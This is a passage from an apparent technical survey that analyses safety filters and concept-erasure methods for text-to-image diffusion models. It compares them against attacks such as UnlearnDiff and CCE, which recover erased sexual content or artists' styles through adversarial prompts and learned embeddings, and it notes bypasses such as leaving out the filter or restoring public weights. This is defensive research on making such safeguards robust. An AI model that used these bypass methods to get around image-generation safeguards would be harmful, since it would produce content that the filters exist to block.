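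### SAGE: choosing the subspace by predicted risk

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system from Alibaba for current image models. The system keeps SAFREE's leave-one-out test but changes the steps before and after it. A small classifier first uses the text embedding to grade the prompt for sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters. The system blocks the worst prompts and passes harmless ones on unchanged. SAGE, the component that edits embeddings, acts only on the prompts in between.

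The concept list has 34 entries in English and Chinese: 13 for sexual content, 11 for gore and two for each character. SAGE builds $P_C$ only from the groups the classifier detects. For a prompt about Doraemon, for example, SAGE removes the directions for that character and keeps those for blood.

For each token, SAGE calculates the ratio $r_i$ of its leave-one-out distance to the average of the others, as SAFREE does. SAFREE then makes a yes-or-no decision, so two tokens with almost identical ratios can receive opposite treatment. SAGE blends the original vector with the projected one instead:

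$$\tilde p_i=(1-g_i)\,p_i+g_i\,(I-P_C)P_{\mathcal I}\,p_i,\qquad g_i=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{r_i-(1+\alpha)}{\tau}\right).$$

At the threshold, $g_i$ is one half. The width $\tau$ has one value above the threshold and another below it, so a developer can make the gate close quickly for suspicious tokens and open slowly for the rest. SAGE also reverses the order of SAFREE's two projections. In the earlier example, $(2,2)$ becomes $(0,2)$, which has no component along the unwanted axis but no longer lies on the diagonal. SAGE uses the edited embedding for all denoising steps.

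Wang and colleagues compared both filters on prompts the classifier had flagged. Success is the percentage of unsafe images that became safe, and disturbance is the percentage of harmless images whose content changed noticeably.

| Image model | Success: SAFREE | Success: SAGE | Disturbance: SAFREE | Disturbance: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2 | 67.0 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7 | 55.9 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
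| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4 | 29.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2 | 67.6 | 10.0 | 4.9 |
| InternVL-U | 29.2 | 54.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

SAGE is better on both measures for all five models. Its thresholds differ by model and type of content, and Wang and colleagues tested the design only as a whole, so how much the soft gate contributes to the gain is unknown. Even with SAGE, between a third and 70% of the unsafe images remained unsafe, and the prompts were ordinary descriptions, not attacks.

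A soft gate changes little for an embedding outside the listed words. Such a token has a ratio close to 1, so SAGE may blend in much of the projected vector where SAFREE would do nothing, but $I-P_C$ still removes only the listed directions. The classifier is another weak point, because SAGE never runs on prompts the classifier grades as harmless. Wang and colleagues list adversarial rewriting and the finite concept set as problems for future work.

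InGuard's last component checks the developing image instead of the prompt. About halfway through denoising, it estimates the finished image from the current latent and stops the generation if a second classifier finds unsafe content. With all components active, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended safely (a blocked request counts as safe), compared with 44% to 57% for the unprotected models. A detector of this kind could catch a church generated from an unlisted embedding if the image looks like the churches in the detector's training data.

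### SafeRedir: moving tokens towards a safe prompt

In *SafeRedir*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the projection with a learned shift. They trained a small network on 600 pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, half of them with adversarial wording. For each pair, subtracting the unsafe prompt's text embedding from the safe one's gives the shift that the network should learn for each token. A projection only removes the concept, while this shift moves the embedding towards that of an actual harmless prompt.

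At each denoising step, the network receives the text embedding, the current latent and the step number. If it judges the state unsafe, it changes each token to

$$\hat p_i=p_i+\kappa\,a_i\,m_i\,\lVert p_i\rVert_2\,\tilde\Delta_i,$$

where $\tilde\Delta_i$ is the direction of the shift and $a_i$ its predicted strength. The mask $m_i$ is close to zero for tokens that have nothing to do with the concept, and $\kappa$ is a fixed setting (1.5 for sexual content, 2 for Van Gogh and churches). The new embedding stays in use for several steps before the network checks again.

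Unlike SAFREE and CE-SDWV, SafeRedir uses the latent to help detect a concept. On adversarial prompts for sexual content, a text-only detector recognised 51.68% of the unsafe states, averaged over all steps. Adding the latent and the step number raised this to 74.72%, and the detector flagged 99.60% of prompts at some step. Early latents are almost pure noise, so detection from the latent alone starts close to chance. A learned embedding that looks harmless as text may therefore go undetected until much of the picture has formed. The training pairs, including the adversarial ones, were all written prompts, so it is unknown how the network would move a learned embedding. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can type prompts but can't insert vectors.

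They also added SafeRedir, without retraining it, to ten models that other methods had already changed. The table shows UnlearnDiff's success rates in percent on five of these models before and after adding SafeRedir. The last row is the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 with SafeRedir alone.

| Model | Sexual content | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 56.25 → 0.00 | 69.38 → 56.25 | 23.44 → 3.12 |
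| UCE | 82.81 → 12.50 | 95.31 → 59.38 | 53.12 → 31.25 |
| RECE | 39.06 → 6.25 | 76.56 → 50.78 | 19.53 → 10.94 |
| MACE | 62.50 → 37.50 | 81.25 → 44.53 | 20.31 → 17.19 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.69 → 3.38 | 53.12 → 53.12 | 7.81 → 4.69 |
| No erasure, SafeRedir only | 9.38 | 50.16 | 3.12 |

SafeRedir improved nearly every erased model, but the last row makes the benefit of combining it with erasure less clear. For churches, none of the eight erased models that Liu and colleagues tested with SafeRedir did better than the unerased model with SafeRedir, and UCE did ten times worse. This is probably because SafeRedir learned from the original model's latents, which erasure changes. Combined with ESD, SafeRedir works very well for sexual content, but Van Gogh's style still returns in more than half of the attempts. On UCE, the rates are close to those of SubDefense at rank 20, where the UnlearnDiff attack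 still succeeded 52.78% of the time for Van Gogh and 39.78% for churches, although the two tests used different prompts.

SafeRedir seems to do little harm to ordinary pictures. On prompts for sexual content that included a person, 95.60% of its images still showed a person, compared with 96.56% for the original model. The module takes up 50 MB and slows generation by less than 1.5%. Like the other filters in this section, it runs as software around the model, so anyone with a copy of the model can leave it out.

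Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the filter. They added a term to UnlearnDiff's loss that rewards prompts the detector classifies as safe, and varied its weight. The success rate for sexual content stayed between 1.56% and 7.81%, below the 9.38% of the standard attack, which ignores the detector. Since the attack did worse when it took the defence into account, it probably used that knowledge poorly, and the result is weak evidence of how a better-designed attack would perform.

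## Learning the concept subspace from images with SAFER

SAFREE and its successors need a list of words or example prompts for the concept, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out. SAFER, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues proposed in March 2025, learns the concept from pictures and builds the projection into the image network's weights. It also works on the text embedding. (SubDefense comes from a different group, Chen, Zhang and colleagues.)

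### From a painting to a direction

For Van Gogh, SAFER starts from one of his paintings and uses textual inversion to learn a token for it. It then puts the token into many prompts that ChatGPT helped to write, such as "a painting of {object} inspired by the style of {token}", with a different object each time. The text encoder turns the $N$ prompts into vectors $e_1,\dots,e_N$, which form the columns of a matrix $E$. A singular value decomposition, $E=U\Sigma V^\top$, gives the direction along which these vectors are longest overall:

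$$u=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert_2=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}(u^\top e_i)^2 .$$

This is the first column of $U$. SAFER treats it as the concept and removes it with $P=I-uu^\top$.

The paper stacks the embeddings as rows, but the method only works if they are columns. With rows, the first column of $U$ would have one entry per prompt and could not be a direction in embedding space. CLIP's encoder also returns 77 vectors for each prompt, one per position, and the paper does not specify how $e_i$ is obtained from them.

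### Folding the projection into the weights

A cross-attention layer computes its keys as $W_Kc$. If the text embedding $c$ first goes through the projection, the result is

$$W_K(Pc)=(W_KP)\,c,\qquad W_KP=W_K-(W_Ku)\,u^\top .$$

A developer can therefore replace $W_K$ with $W_KP$ and $W_V$ with $W_VP$ and get exactly the same images as filtering the text embedding. The matrices keep their size, so generation is no slower. Chen, Zhu and colleagues write the new weights as $P$ times the old ones, which is the same operation in code that multiplies row vectors by weight matrices.

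They argue that this makes the defence hard to bypass even for users with full access to the parameters. This is partly right, because the edited matrix maps $u$ to zero, so nobody can work out $W_Ku$ from it. But the original weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4 are public, so a user can copy the old cross-attention matrices back into the model. The argument is stronger for a model whose developer never released the original weights.

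Folding the projection into the network means that any attack on the edited model optimises through it. The tests of SubDefense left open whether their attacks did so.

### Adding more paintings

Van Gogh painted in several manners, so one painting may not be enough. SAFER expands the subspace as follows:

1. Learn $u_1$ from a first image $x_1$ and set $P=I-u_1u_1^\top$.
2. For each further image $x_j$, use an image-recognition network to compute feature vectors for $x_1$ and $x_j$, and take their cosine similarity.
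3. If the similarity is above a threshold $\tau$, learn $u_j$ from $x_j$ and replace $P$ with $P\,(I-u_ju_j^\top)$.
4. When no images are left, multiply $P$ into the weights.

The rule in step 3 seems to work against its purpose, because it adds paintings that resemble the first one and skips the most different ones, which the first direction is least likely to cover. The threshold may be meant to exclude pictures that don't show the concept at all, but then it would have to be low. Chen, Zhu and colleagues don't report the threshold's value or the number of reference images.

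The update is also flawed because a product of two projections removes both directions completely only if they are at right angles, and SAFER does not ensure this. For example, removing $(7,1,0)$ and then $(3,4,0)$, the pair from the SubDefense example, from the vector $(5,0,2)$ leaves $(0.4,-0.3,2)$, while the full projection formula would leave $(0,0,2)$. The remainder is small here, but it grows as the directions become more alike. If they are nearly parallel, the product removes little more than removing one direction alone would. Paintings that pass a similarity test may well produce such directions. Making each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones before removing it would solve the problem.

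### Does the leading direction carry the concept?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify using a single direction with a model of the prompt embedding:

$$e_i=\alpha_i v+o_i+\kappa_i .$$

Here $v$ is the concept and $\alpha_i$ its strength in prompt $i$, $o_i$ comes from the object in the prompt, and $\kappa_i$ is everything else. They assume that $o_i$ and $\kappa_i$ average to zero and vary independently. Independence removes the cross terms, such as $\mathbb{E}[\alpha_i\,v\,o_i^\top]$, and leaves

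$$\mathbb{E}[e_ie_i^\top]=\mathbb{E}[\alpha_i^2]\,vv^\top+\mathbb{E}[o_io_i^\top]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa_i\kappa_i^\top].$$

The paper also sets the last two terms to zero, again citing independence, and concludes that the embeddings lie roughly along $v$. Setting them to zero is wrong because the diagonal entries of $\mathbb{E}[o_io_i^\top]$ add up to the average squared length of $o_i$, which is zero only if changing the object never changes the embedding.

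With these terms restored, the leading direction may or may not be the concept. Suppose the concept contributes $(1,0)$ to every prompt and the object contributes either $(0,0.5)$ or $(0,-0.5)$. The average squared values along the two axes are 1 and 0.25, so the leading direction is the concept. If the object instead contributes $(0,2)$ or $(0,-2)$, the averages are 1 and 4, and the leading direction is the object.

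Mean-centring the embeddings, as the paper describes, makes the problem worse. The paper gives the concept term the coefficient $\sigma_\alpha^2$, the variance of $\alpha_i$, but $\alpha_i$ should hardly vary because the templates put the same token into every prompt. In the example, subtracting the mean $(1,0)$ leaves $(0,0.5)$ and $(0,-0.5)$, in which the concept no longer appears.

Without centring, the concept remains, along with everything else the prompts have in common. Suppose all prompts share a part $m$ that is unrelated to Van Gogh, orthogonal to $v$ and three times as long as $v$. If the objects vary little, the leading direction is close to $m+v$. Removing this direction takes away 90% of the squared length of $m$ but only 10% of that of $v$.

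CLIP embeddings do have such a shared part. In *DECOR*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) decomposed the embeddings of 20 prompts and found that the first direction mostly follows the padding tokens, which fill unused positions and all point in similar directions. The second to ninth directions held most of the information about the words. If SAFER uses all 77 positions, its leading direction could largely reflect padding.

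The case for SAFER is therefore empirical. For Monet's style and for airplanes, Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that the first singular direction explains most of the variance and far more than the second. This shows that the embeddings lie close to a line. But a large component shared by all the embeddings would have the same effect, so the singular values alone don't show that the line represents the concept.

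The generated images are better evidence that the first direction for Van Gogh captures his style. Removing it removed the style but kept the objects, while removing the second direction left the style in place. The researchers also amplified the first direction by applying $I+\lambda uu^\top$ to prompts for a sunflower and a village that named no style. As $\lambda$ grew, swirling brushwork and strong colour contrasts appeared. A direction that held only padding would be unlikely to have this effect. However, Van Gogh painted both subjects, so an office or a motorway would have been a harder test.

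Related work also supports using the leading directions. *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (2024) reports that setting the two largest singular values to zero removes unwanted glasses or beards, whereas zeroing the 70 smallest leaves them in. In *Negation without Confusion* (2026), Park, Singh and colleagues got their best results on prompts such as "a bakery without bread" by using the first direction alone. They also found that simply projecting out the unwanted direction can damage the rest of the scene, because "bakery" and "bread" overlap in the embedding. SAFER's templates avoid this overlap by combining a style with unrelated objects, but users' prompts often don't avoid it.

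### Styles, objects and sexual content

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested SAFER on Stable Diffusion v1.4. To score style erasure, they matched each generated image with the most similar real painting and averaged the similarities. A good method gives a low score for the erased painter and keeps the scores for other painters high. AC, one of the comparison methods, fine-tunes the U-Net to treat the erased concept like a more general one.

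| Model | Van Gogh, erased | Picasso, erased | Monet, erased | Others, Van Gogh erased | Others, Picasso erased | Others, Monet erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (no erasure) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| SAFER | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| AC | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| MACE | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SPM | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
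| UCE | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

SAFER has the lowest score for each erased painter, though its score is only slightly lower than AC's for Van Gogh and MACE's for Monet. The paper describes the effect on other styles as minimal. That is fair for Monet, whose erasure lowers the other painters' scores by 0.04, but erasing Van Gogh lowers them by 0.20. UCE and SPM preserve the other painters slightly better when erasing Van Gogh, but they leave much more of his style.

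For objects, the researchers erased each of ten classes in turn, including airplanes and cats, and used CLIP to classify 200 images of the erased class. They repeated the test with synonyms, such as "jet" and "aircraft" for "airplane". The figures are the percentage of images that CLIP classified as the erased class, averaged over the ten classes.

| Model | Erased object | Synonyms | Other objects |
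|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.63 | 83.64 | 98.63 |
| ESD | 18.27 | 16.26 | 86.76 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 98.45 |
| MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 97.35 |
| SAFER | 8.20 | 7.99 | 91.14 |

SAFER handles synonyms best, as expected from learning the concept from images. But it lowers scores on the other objects by 7.5 points, compared with 1.3 for MACE, and by 12 points when the erased class is "cat". Losses this large suggest that the leading direction may contain more than the concept.

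On prompts for sexual content, a detector counted 22 exposed body parts with SAFER, 29 with MACE, 58 with ESD and 376 with the original model. The gap between SAFER and MACE is too small to rank them. The paper reports no FID for ordinary captions, so its evidence on quality comes from the painters and objects that were not erased.

An ablation on Monet shows what each step adds, using only example images. A direction learned from his name failed when the prompt mentioned "water lily". One learned from the painting *Water Lilies* worked on that prompt but left traces of his style when the prompt mentioned "impression sunrise", the title of another painting. Adding more paintings removed those traces. A single image therefore seems to cover mainly the prompts close to it, and the concept takes up more than the one direction in the model above.

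### Untested against attacks

Synonyms and painting titles are the hardest inputs in these experiments. Chen, Zhu and colleagues didn't run UnlearnDiff or CCE, and they didn't apply SAFER to an already erased model.

CURE is the closest substitute for SAFER, as it also decomposes encoded prompts and folds the result into the key and value weights. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun et al., 2026) tested CURE on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Frida Kahlo. On average, CURE lowered the share of images in the erased style from 65.5% to 42.7% on varied ordinary prompts and from 55.5% to 38.2% on adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts. FID rose from 13.20 to 14.05. CURE removes its directions less completely than SAFER and shields other concepts, so SAFER might suppress the erased style more.

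Moon and colleagues also found that a subspace built from text embeddings generalises poorly to new wordings of a concept, a weakness that SAFER probably shares. They used the same six prompts per concept to build one subspace from text embeddings and another from the cross-attention layers' outputs during denoising. They then trained a simple classifier on each to recognise the concept in differently worded prompts. The text-embedding classifier recognised only about a fifth as many of these prompts as the other classifier. SAFER's learned token may capture more than a name does, but its subspace still comes from encoded templates. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey that discusses SAFER, notes that such methods depend heavily on how accurately they estimate the subspace.

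### Compared with SubDefense

SubDefense projects the token embeddings before the transformer processes them, while SAFER projects the text embeddings that come out. Like SAFREE, SAFER therefore needs no separate step for an attacker's new token, and the transformer still receives the kind of input it was trained on. SAFER also gives the attacker less control. Against SubDefense, an attacker can compensate for a removed component by lengthening the token embedding. CLIP's encoder ends with a normalisation layer that keeps text embeddings at similar lengths, so a longer token embedding doesn't simply produce a longer text embedding. The attacker can still look for a token whose text embedding points in a different direction.

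SAFER removes one direction per accepted image, so probably a handful, while SubDefense removes 20 or 100. But SAFER picks the direction in which its prompts are strongest, and harmless prompts may be strong there too. Tu and colleagues found that unrelated content lost detail with CE-SDWV, which also removes only a few directions from the text embedding. SAFER and SubDefense also work in different spaces, so the number of directions each removes is a poor guide to the damage it does.

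It provides just as little evidence about security, because SAFER learns all its tokens on the unprotected model and never checks whether textual inversion still works after the edit. SubDefense searches again after each removal, so its later directions show what the earlier ones missed. A developer could test SAFER's edited model with textual inversion. They could also use SAFER on an erased model by learning the tokens there and multiplying that model's key and value matrices by $P$. The tokens would then represent what the erasure left behind, instead of a concept that the original model draws readily from its name.

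## Retraining against recovered embeddings with RECE, STEREO and SuMa

RECE, STEREO and SuMa search for embeddings that bring the concept back after erasure, a step that SAFER leaves out. They then change the image network's weights so that those embeddings no longer bring it back. As with SAFER, any attack on the finished model has to work with the defence in place.

### RECE: calculating the embedding

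Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, calculate a harmful embedding instead of searching for one. They start from UCE, which replaces every key and value matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert Wc-W^{\text{old}}c^*\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_j\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W^{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2 .$$

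Here $c$ is the text embedding of the concept, $c^*$ that of a harmless replacement such as the empty prompt, and the $c_j$ belong to concepts that should survive. If there are no such concepts, the solution is

$$W^{\text{new}}=W^{\text{old}}B,\qquad B=I+\frac{(c^*-c)\,c^\top}{\lambda_2+\lVert c\rVert_2^2}.$$

The edit changes an embedding's effect only through the embedding's component along $c$. When $\lambda_2$ is small, the network responds to $c$ almost exactly as it used to respond to $c^*$.

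RECE then solves for the embedding $c'$ that gives the edited model the keys and values that $c$ gave the original:

$$c'=\arg\min_{x}\ \sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}x-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_2^2=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c .$$

The sums run over all key and value matrices. This is a system of linear equations, so it needs no training.

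Without the penalty ($\lambda=0$), an exact solution almost always exists, because $B$ is invertible unless $\lambda_2+c^\top c^*=0$. Inverting it gives

$$c'=B^{-1}c=c+\frac{\lVert c\rVert_2^2}{\lambda_2+c^\top c^*}\,(c-c^*).$$

For example, take $\lambda_2=0$, $c=(2,1)$ and $c^*=(1,2)$. After the edit, the network responds to $(2,1)$ as it previously did to $(1,2)$, but it responds to $(3.25,-0.25)$ as it previously did to $(2,1)$. UCE has moved the concept elsewhere in the text-embedding space without deleting it.

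Gong and colleagues apply the same edit to $c'$, solve for the next embedding and repeat, using three rounds for sexual content and one for artistic styles. The penalty keeps $c'$ short, and erasing a short vector changes the weights less. Without the penalty, the model struggled to draw unrelated things. After three rounds, the next calculated embedding no longer produced sexual content, so they stopped to avoid further damage. However, they checked this with one image per round, and the penalty rules out long solutions. A series of invertible edits is still invertible, so some text embedding can still restore the original keys and values, and the defence works only if the text encoder can't produce it.

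RECE takes 3.4 seconds and changes 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters, while ESD takes about an hour. RECE also resists prompts that try to recover sexual content better than UCE does, lowering UnlearnDiff's success rate from 79.58% to 65.49%. Gong and colleagues did not test it against CCE, but Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) did in *STEREO*. The table gives their attack success rates in percent. Their test object was the tench, a freshwater fish.

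| Model | Sexual content, UnlearnDiff | Sexual content, CCE | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiff | Van Gogh, CCE | Tench, UnlearnDiff | Tench, CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.27 | 94.73 | 90.0 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| UCE | 70.52 | 70.52 | 90.0 | 76.8 | 16.0 | 93.6 |
| RECE | 53.08 | 46.31 | 64.0 | 55.2 | 28.0 | 93.6 |
| RACE | 30.68 | 83.15 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 14.0 | 92.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.40 | 66.31 | 4.0 | 51.8 | 2.0 | 91.0 |

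RECE lowers CCE's success rate by more than 20 points for sexual content and Van Gogh but has no effect on it for the tench. Some of these differences may reflect how well CCE's single search went, which may also be why CCE did better on RACE's model than on the original for Van Gogh.

### Why training against existing words doesn't stop new tokens

AdvUnlearn nearly eliminates UnlearnDiff's successes in all three tests, but CCE still succeeds at least half the time. For "garbage truck", Saha and colleagues report that UnlearnDiff succeeded in 2.03% of cases on a model trained with AdvUnlearn, while CCE succeeded in 91.32%, compared with 97.14% for CCE on the original model. The gap between the attacks was smaller in the earlier test by Nguyen and colleagues, where CCE succeeded in 68% of cases. The garbage truck results are surprisingly close to those for the tench, where UnlearnDiff succeeded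 in 2.0% of cases and CCE in 91.0% against AdvUnlearn. Against STEREO, CCE succeeded in 9.76% of cases for garbage trucks and 9.78% for the tench. A truck and a fish would not normally give such similar results, so the two tests may not be independent evidence.

The earlier explanation for the gap was that these methods train against existing words, while CCE's free vector can lie outside what those words produce. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) instead describes AdvUnlearn and RACE as starting from the concept's own embedding with a small random change and improving it over a few steps, so they search continuous vectors, but only ones close to the concept's name. To save time, AdvUnlearn estimates the loss from one new noise sample per step, and RACE uses the same sample throughout.

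To measure the effect of these shortcuts, Yin and colleagues attacked partly erased ESD models and scored how well the resulting images matched the concept. The average CLIP score over three concepts was 26.22 with 100 noise samples, 24.97 with ten and 23.79 with one. For Van Gogh, ten samples did as well as 100 (27.24 and 27.27), yet CCE recovers his style from AdvUnlearn's model in over half of cases. Noisy estimates therefore can't fully explain this, at least for Van Gogh, and the narrow search region probably matters more.

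Their own method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample but rewards embeddings whose text embedding resembles that of the concept. This raises the average score from 23.79 to 24.73, and the whole method takes about four minutes per concept. It then trains the text encoder to move these embeddings away from the concept's original text embedding while keeping them near their own. If an embedding's original output were identical to the concept's, these two parts of the loss would add up to

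$$(1+s)+\alpha(1-s)=1+\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,s,$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the new output and the old one. For $\alpha<1$ the encoder would turn the output as far away as possible, and for $\alpha>1$ it would leave the output alone. S-GRACE therefore depends on finding embeddings that evoke the concept without matching it exactly. Yin and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods, but the reward for similarity may steer the search away from the unfamiliar embeddings that CCE can use.

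DES also retrains the text encoder, using only written prompts. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) trains it on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each unsafe prompt, DES takes the least similar safe embedding, subtracts some of the concept's direction and trains the encoder to output the result. Other losses keep the embeddings of safe prompts in place and move the embedding of the concept's name to that of the empty prompt. Training takes 90 seconds, and DES preserves ordinary image generation better than AdvUnlearn (a CLIP score of 25.52 instead of 23.82, with 26.46 for the original model). Ahn and Jung include CCE among their white-box attacks, but their headline attack success rate of 0.52% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 isn't specific to CCE.

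### STEREO: collecting embeddings before erasing them

STEREO runs a search like CCE's during training. Its first stage erases the concept from the U-Net, uses textual inversion to learn a token that restores the concept, erases again with that token included, and searches for another. Each round damages the model further, so Srivatsan and colleagues discard this model and keep only the tokens.

The second stage returns to the original model and erases the concept's name and all the learned tokens together. Let $\Delta(p)$ be the difference between the original network's noise predictions with prompt $p$ and with an empty prompt. Leaving out a rescaling step, the new target is

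$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\varnothing}+(\eta-1)\Big[\Delta(p_a)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta(p_k^*)\Big],$$

where the $p_k^*$ are prompts with learned tokens, $\eta$ sets the strength, and $p_a$ is an "anchor" prompt that puts the concept in a harmless setting. For example, subtracting "church" from "a church on a snowy hill" should leave a snowy hill. At each training step, STEREO picks either the concept's name or one of the learned tokens and trains the network to predict $\hat\epsilon$ for it.

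The choice of target greatly affects the results. The next table shows results for sexual content. The methods in its last three rows all start from the original model and use the same learned tokens, but have different training objectives. AC, which also appeared in the comparison with SAFER, is the method that Nguyen and colleagues call CA.

| Model | CCE success rate (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
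| Original | 94.73 | 14.13 | 31.33 |
| End of STEREO's first stage | 54.73 | 50.32 | 22.76 |
| Retrained with ESD's objective | 35.78 | 38.06 | 26.25 |
| Retrained with AC's objective | 86.31 | 19.85 | 29.93 |
| Retrained with STEREO's objective | 4.21 | 15.70 | 30.23 |

The first-stage model generates very poor images, yet CCE still succeeds more than half the time. Damage to the U-Net, at least, doesn't reliably stop a learned token. This is relevant to whether SubDefense's protection at high ranks came from general damage.

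STEREO also lowered CCE's success rate to 17.0% for Van Gogh and 9.78% for the tench, and UnlearnDiff failed in every case for both. The defence and the attack used different search images, so the model's resistance was not limited to tokens found with one set of pictures. Training took about 42 minutes, less than a third of AdvUnlearn's time. Srivatsan and colleagues say erasing several concepts at once is a likely weakness.

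The 200 anchor prompts per concept are extra data that someone has to write or generate (Srivatsan and colleagues used GPT-4). AEGIS, which Li et al., in *AEGIS* (2026), propose, protects ordinary images without such data by adjusting the training updates. If $g_e$ is the erasure direction and $g_r$ the update meant to preserve everything else, a rule of this kind is

$$g_r'=g_r-\frac{g_r^\top g_e}{\lVert g_e\rVert_2^2}\,g_e\qquad\text{when } g_r^\top g_e<0,$$

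and otherwise leaves $g_r$ alone. The part of the update that would bring the concept back disappears. Li et al. report markedly lower attack success rates for various concepts with similar or better image quality, though this general result doesn't establish how AEGIS holds up against free embeddings.

### SuMa: moving a concept onto its neighbour

Pushing a concept away can also damage nearby concepts. Nguyen and colleagues designed SuMa for narrow concepts such as "garbage truck", whose neighbours are other trucks. They therefore train the network to map the concept to a harmless target.

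They collect tokens much as STEREO does, alternating between CA and textual inversion. From each round $j$ they keep the finished token, $u_j$, and an early one, $v_j$, from step 50 of 500. The early token usually shows a more general version of the concept, such as a cat rather than Grumpy Cat. It also lies closer to the finished token than the written general term does. For "garbage truck", the early token is at a distance of 1.05 from the finished token, and the written general term is at 1.28.

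SuMa puts each token into a prompt, runs the text encoder and applies the original key and value matrices. At layer $i$, the vectors from the early tokens span the *reference subspace*, and $P_i$ projects onto it. With $x_j$ and $y_j$ for the text embeddings of the finished and early tokens, the two subspace losses are

$$L_{\text{proj}}=\sum_{i,j}\lVert (I-P_i)\,W_i x_j\rVert_2^2,\qquad L_{\text{reg}}=\sum_{i,j}\lVert (I-P_i)\,W_i y_j\rVert_2^2 .$$

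Training adjusts the matrices $W_i$ while $P_i$ stays fixed. $L_{\text{proj}}$ penalises the part of the harmful tokens' keys and values that lies outside the reference subspace, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ does the same for the harmless ones. $L_{\text{reg}}$ is zero whenever the harmless vectors stay inside the subspace, even if they swap places or shrink to zero. This is a weaker condition than Nguyen and colleagues' description of $L_{\text{reg}}$ as keeping the reference subspace unchanged.

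The full objective is $L_{\text{CA}}+L_{\text{proj}}+\lambda_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}}$, where CA's loss trains the network to predict the same noise for the concept as it does for the concept's general term. (The printed formula mistakenly swaps the two prompts.) CA's loss is essential, since with the subspace losses alone, CCE succeeded in 76% of cases for Van Gogh and 29% for garbage trucks, compared with 5% and 3% for the full method.

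The choice of reference also affects protection and FID. For Van Gogh, tokens from step 70 were already too close to his style, and CCE succeeded in 37% of cases. Tokens from step 30 protected as well as those from step 50 but raised the FID from 17.18 to 18.82. Using the written general term instead gave CCE a success rate of 11% and an FID of 18.21. Without $L_{\text{reg}}$, the FID was 19.32.

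The next table compares SuMa with STEREO on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The unmodified model has an FID of 17.04 in this test. Success rates are percentages. The style results cover only Van Gogh, and the results for each other category are averages over three concepts.

| Category | CCE: STEREO | CCE: SuMa | UnlearnDiff: STEREO | UnlearnDiff: SuMa | FID: STEREO | FID: SuMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
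| Artistic style | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 28.04 | 17.18 |
| Kinds of object or animal | 5 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 27.33 | 18.33 |
| Celebrities | 2 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 26.33 | 17.94 |
| Characters and one famous cat | 3 | 17 | 5 | 19 | 27.04 | 22.34 |

SuMa lets more attacks through in every category but does far less damage to ordinary images. For Van Gogh, its FID is almost the same as the original model's. All its attack success rates are below the 20% threshold for a defeated attack, though 18% and 19% are too close to the threshold for the difference to be meaningful.

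The gap in image quality between SuMa and STEREO may depend on how Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt STEREO. Their version raises the FID for Van Gogh by 11 points over the original model and stops CCE completely. In Srivatsan and colleagues' own test, STEREO raised the FID by only about two points, and CCE succeeded in 17% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues seem to have compared SuMa with a harsher version of STEREO, so SuMa's advantage in image quality is probably smaller than in their table, and its disadvantage in robustness may be too.

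SuMa works less well for sexual content, because the early tokens already show the concept and there is no harmless reference to move it to. Its results also depend on the underlying erasure method. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced CA with ESD, CCE's success rate stayed at 7–18% on four test concepts, but the FID rose to 20–25. With UCE, CCE succeeded in 47–54% of cases, including 52% for Van Gogh. They attribute UCE's weaker defense to its working only on the attention layers, while CA trains the final noise prediction. SuMa with CA also changes only cross-attention weights, so the difference lies in what the training loss measures. UCE and the subspace losses control keys and values for a few chosen inputs, whereas CA's loss measures the noise that the whole network predicts using them.

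### How many embeddings span a concept

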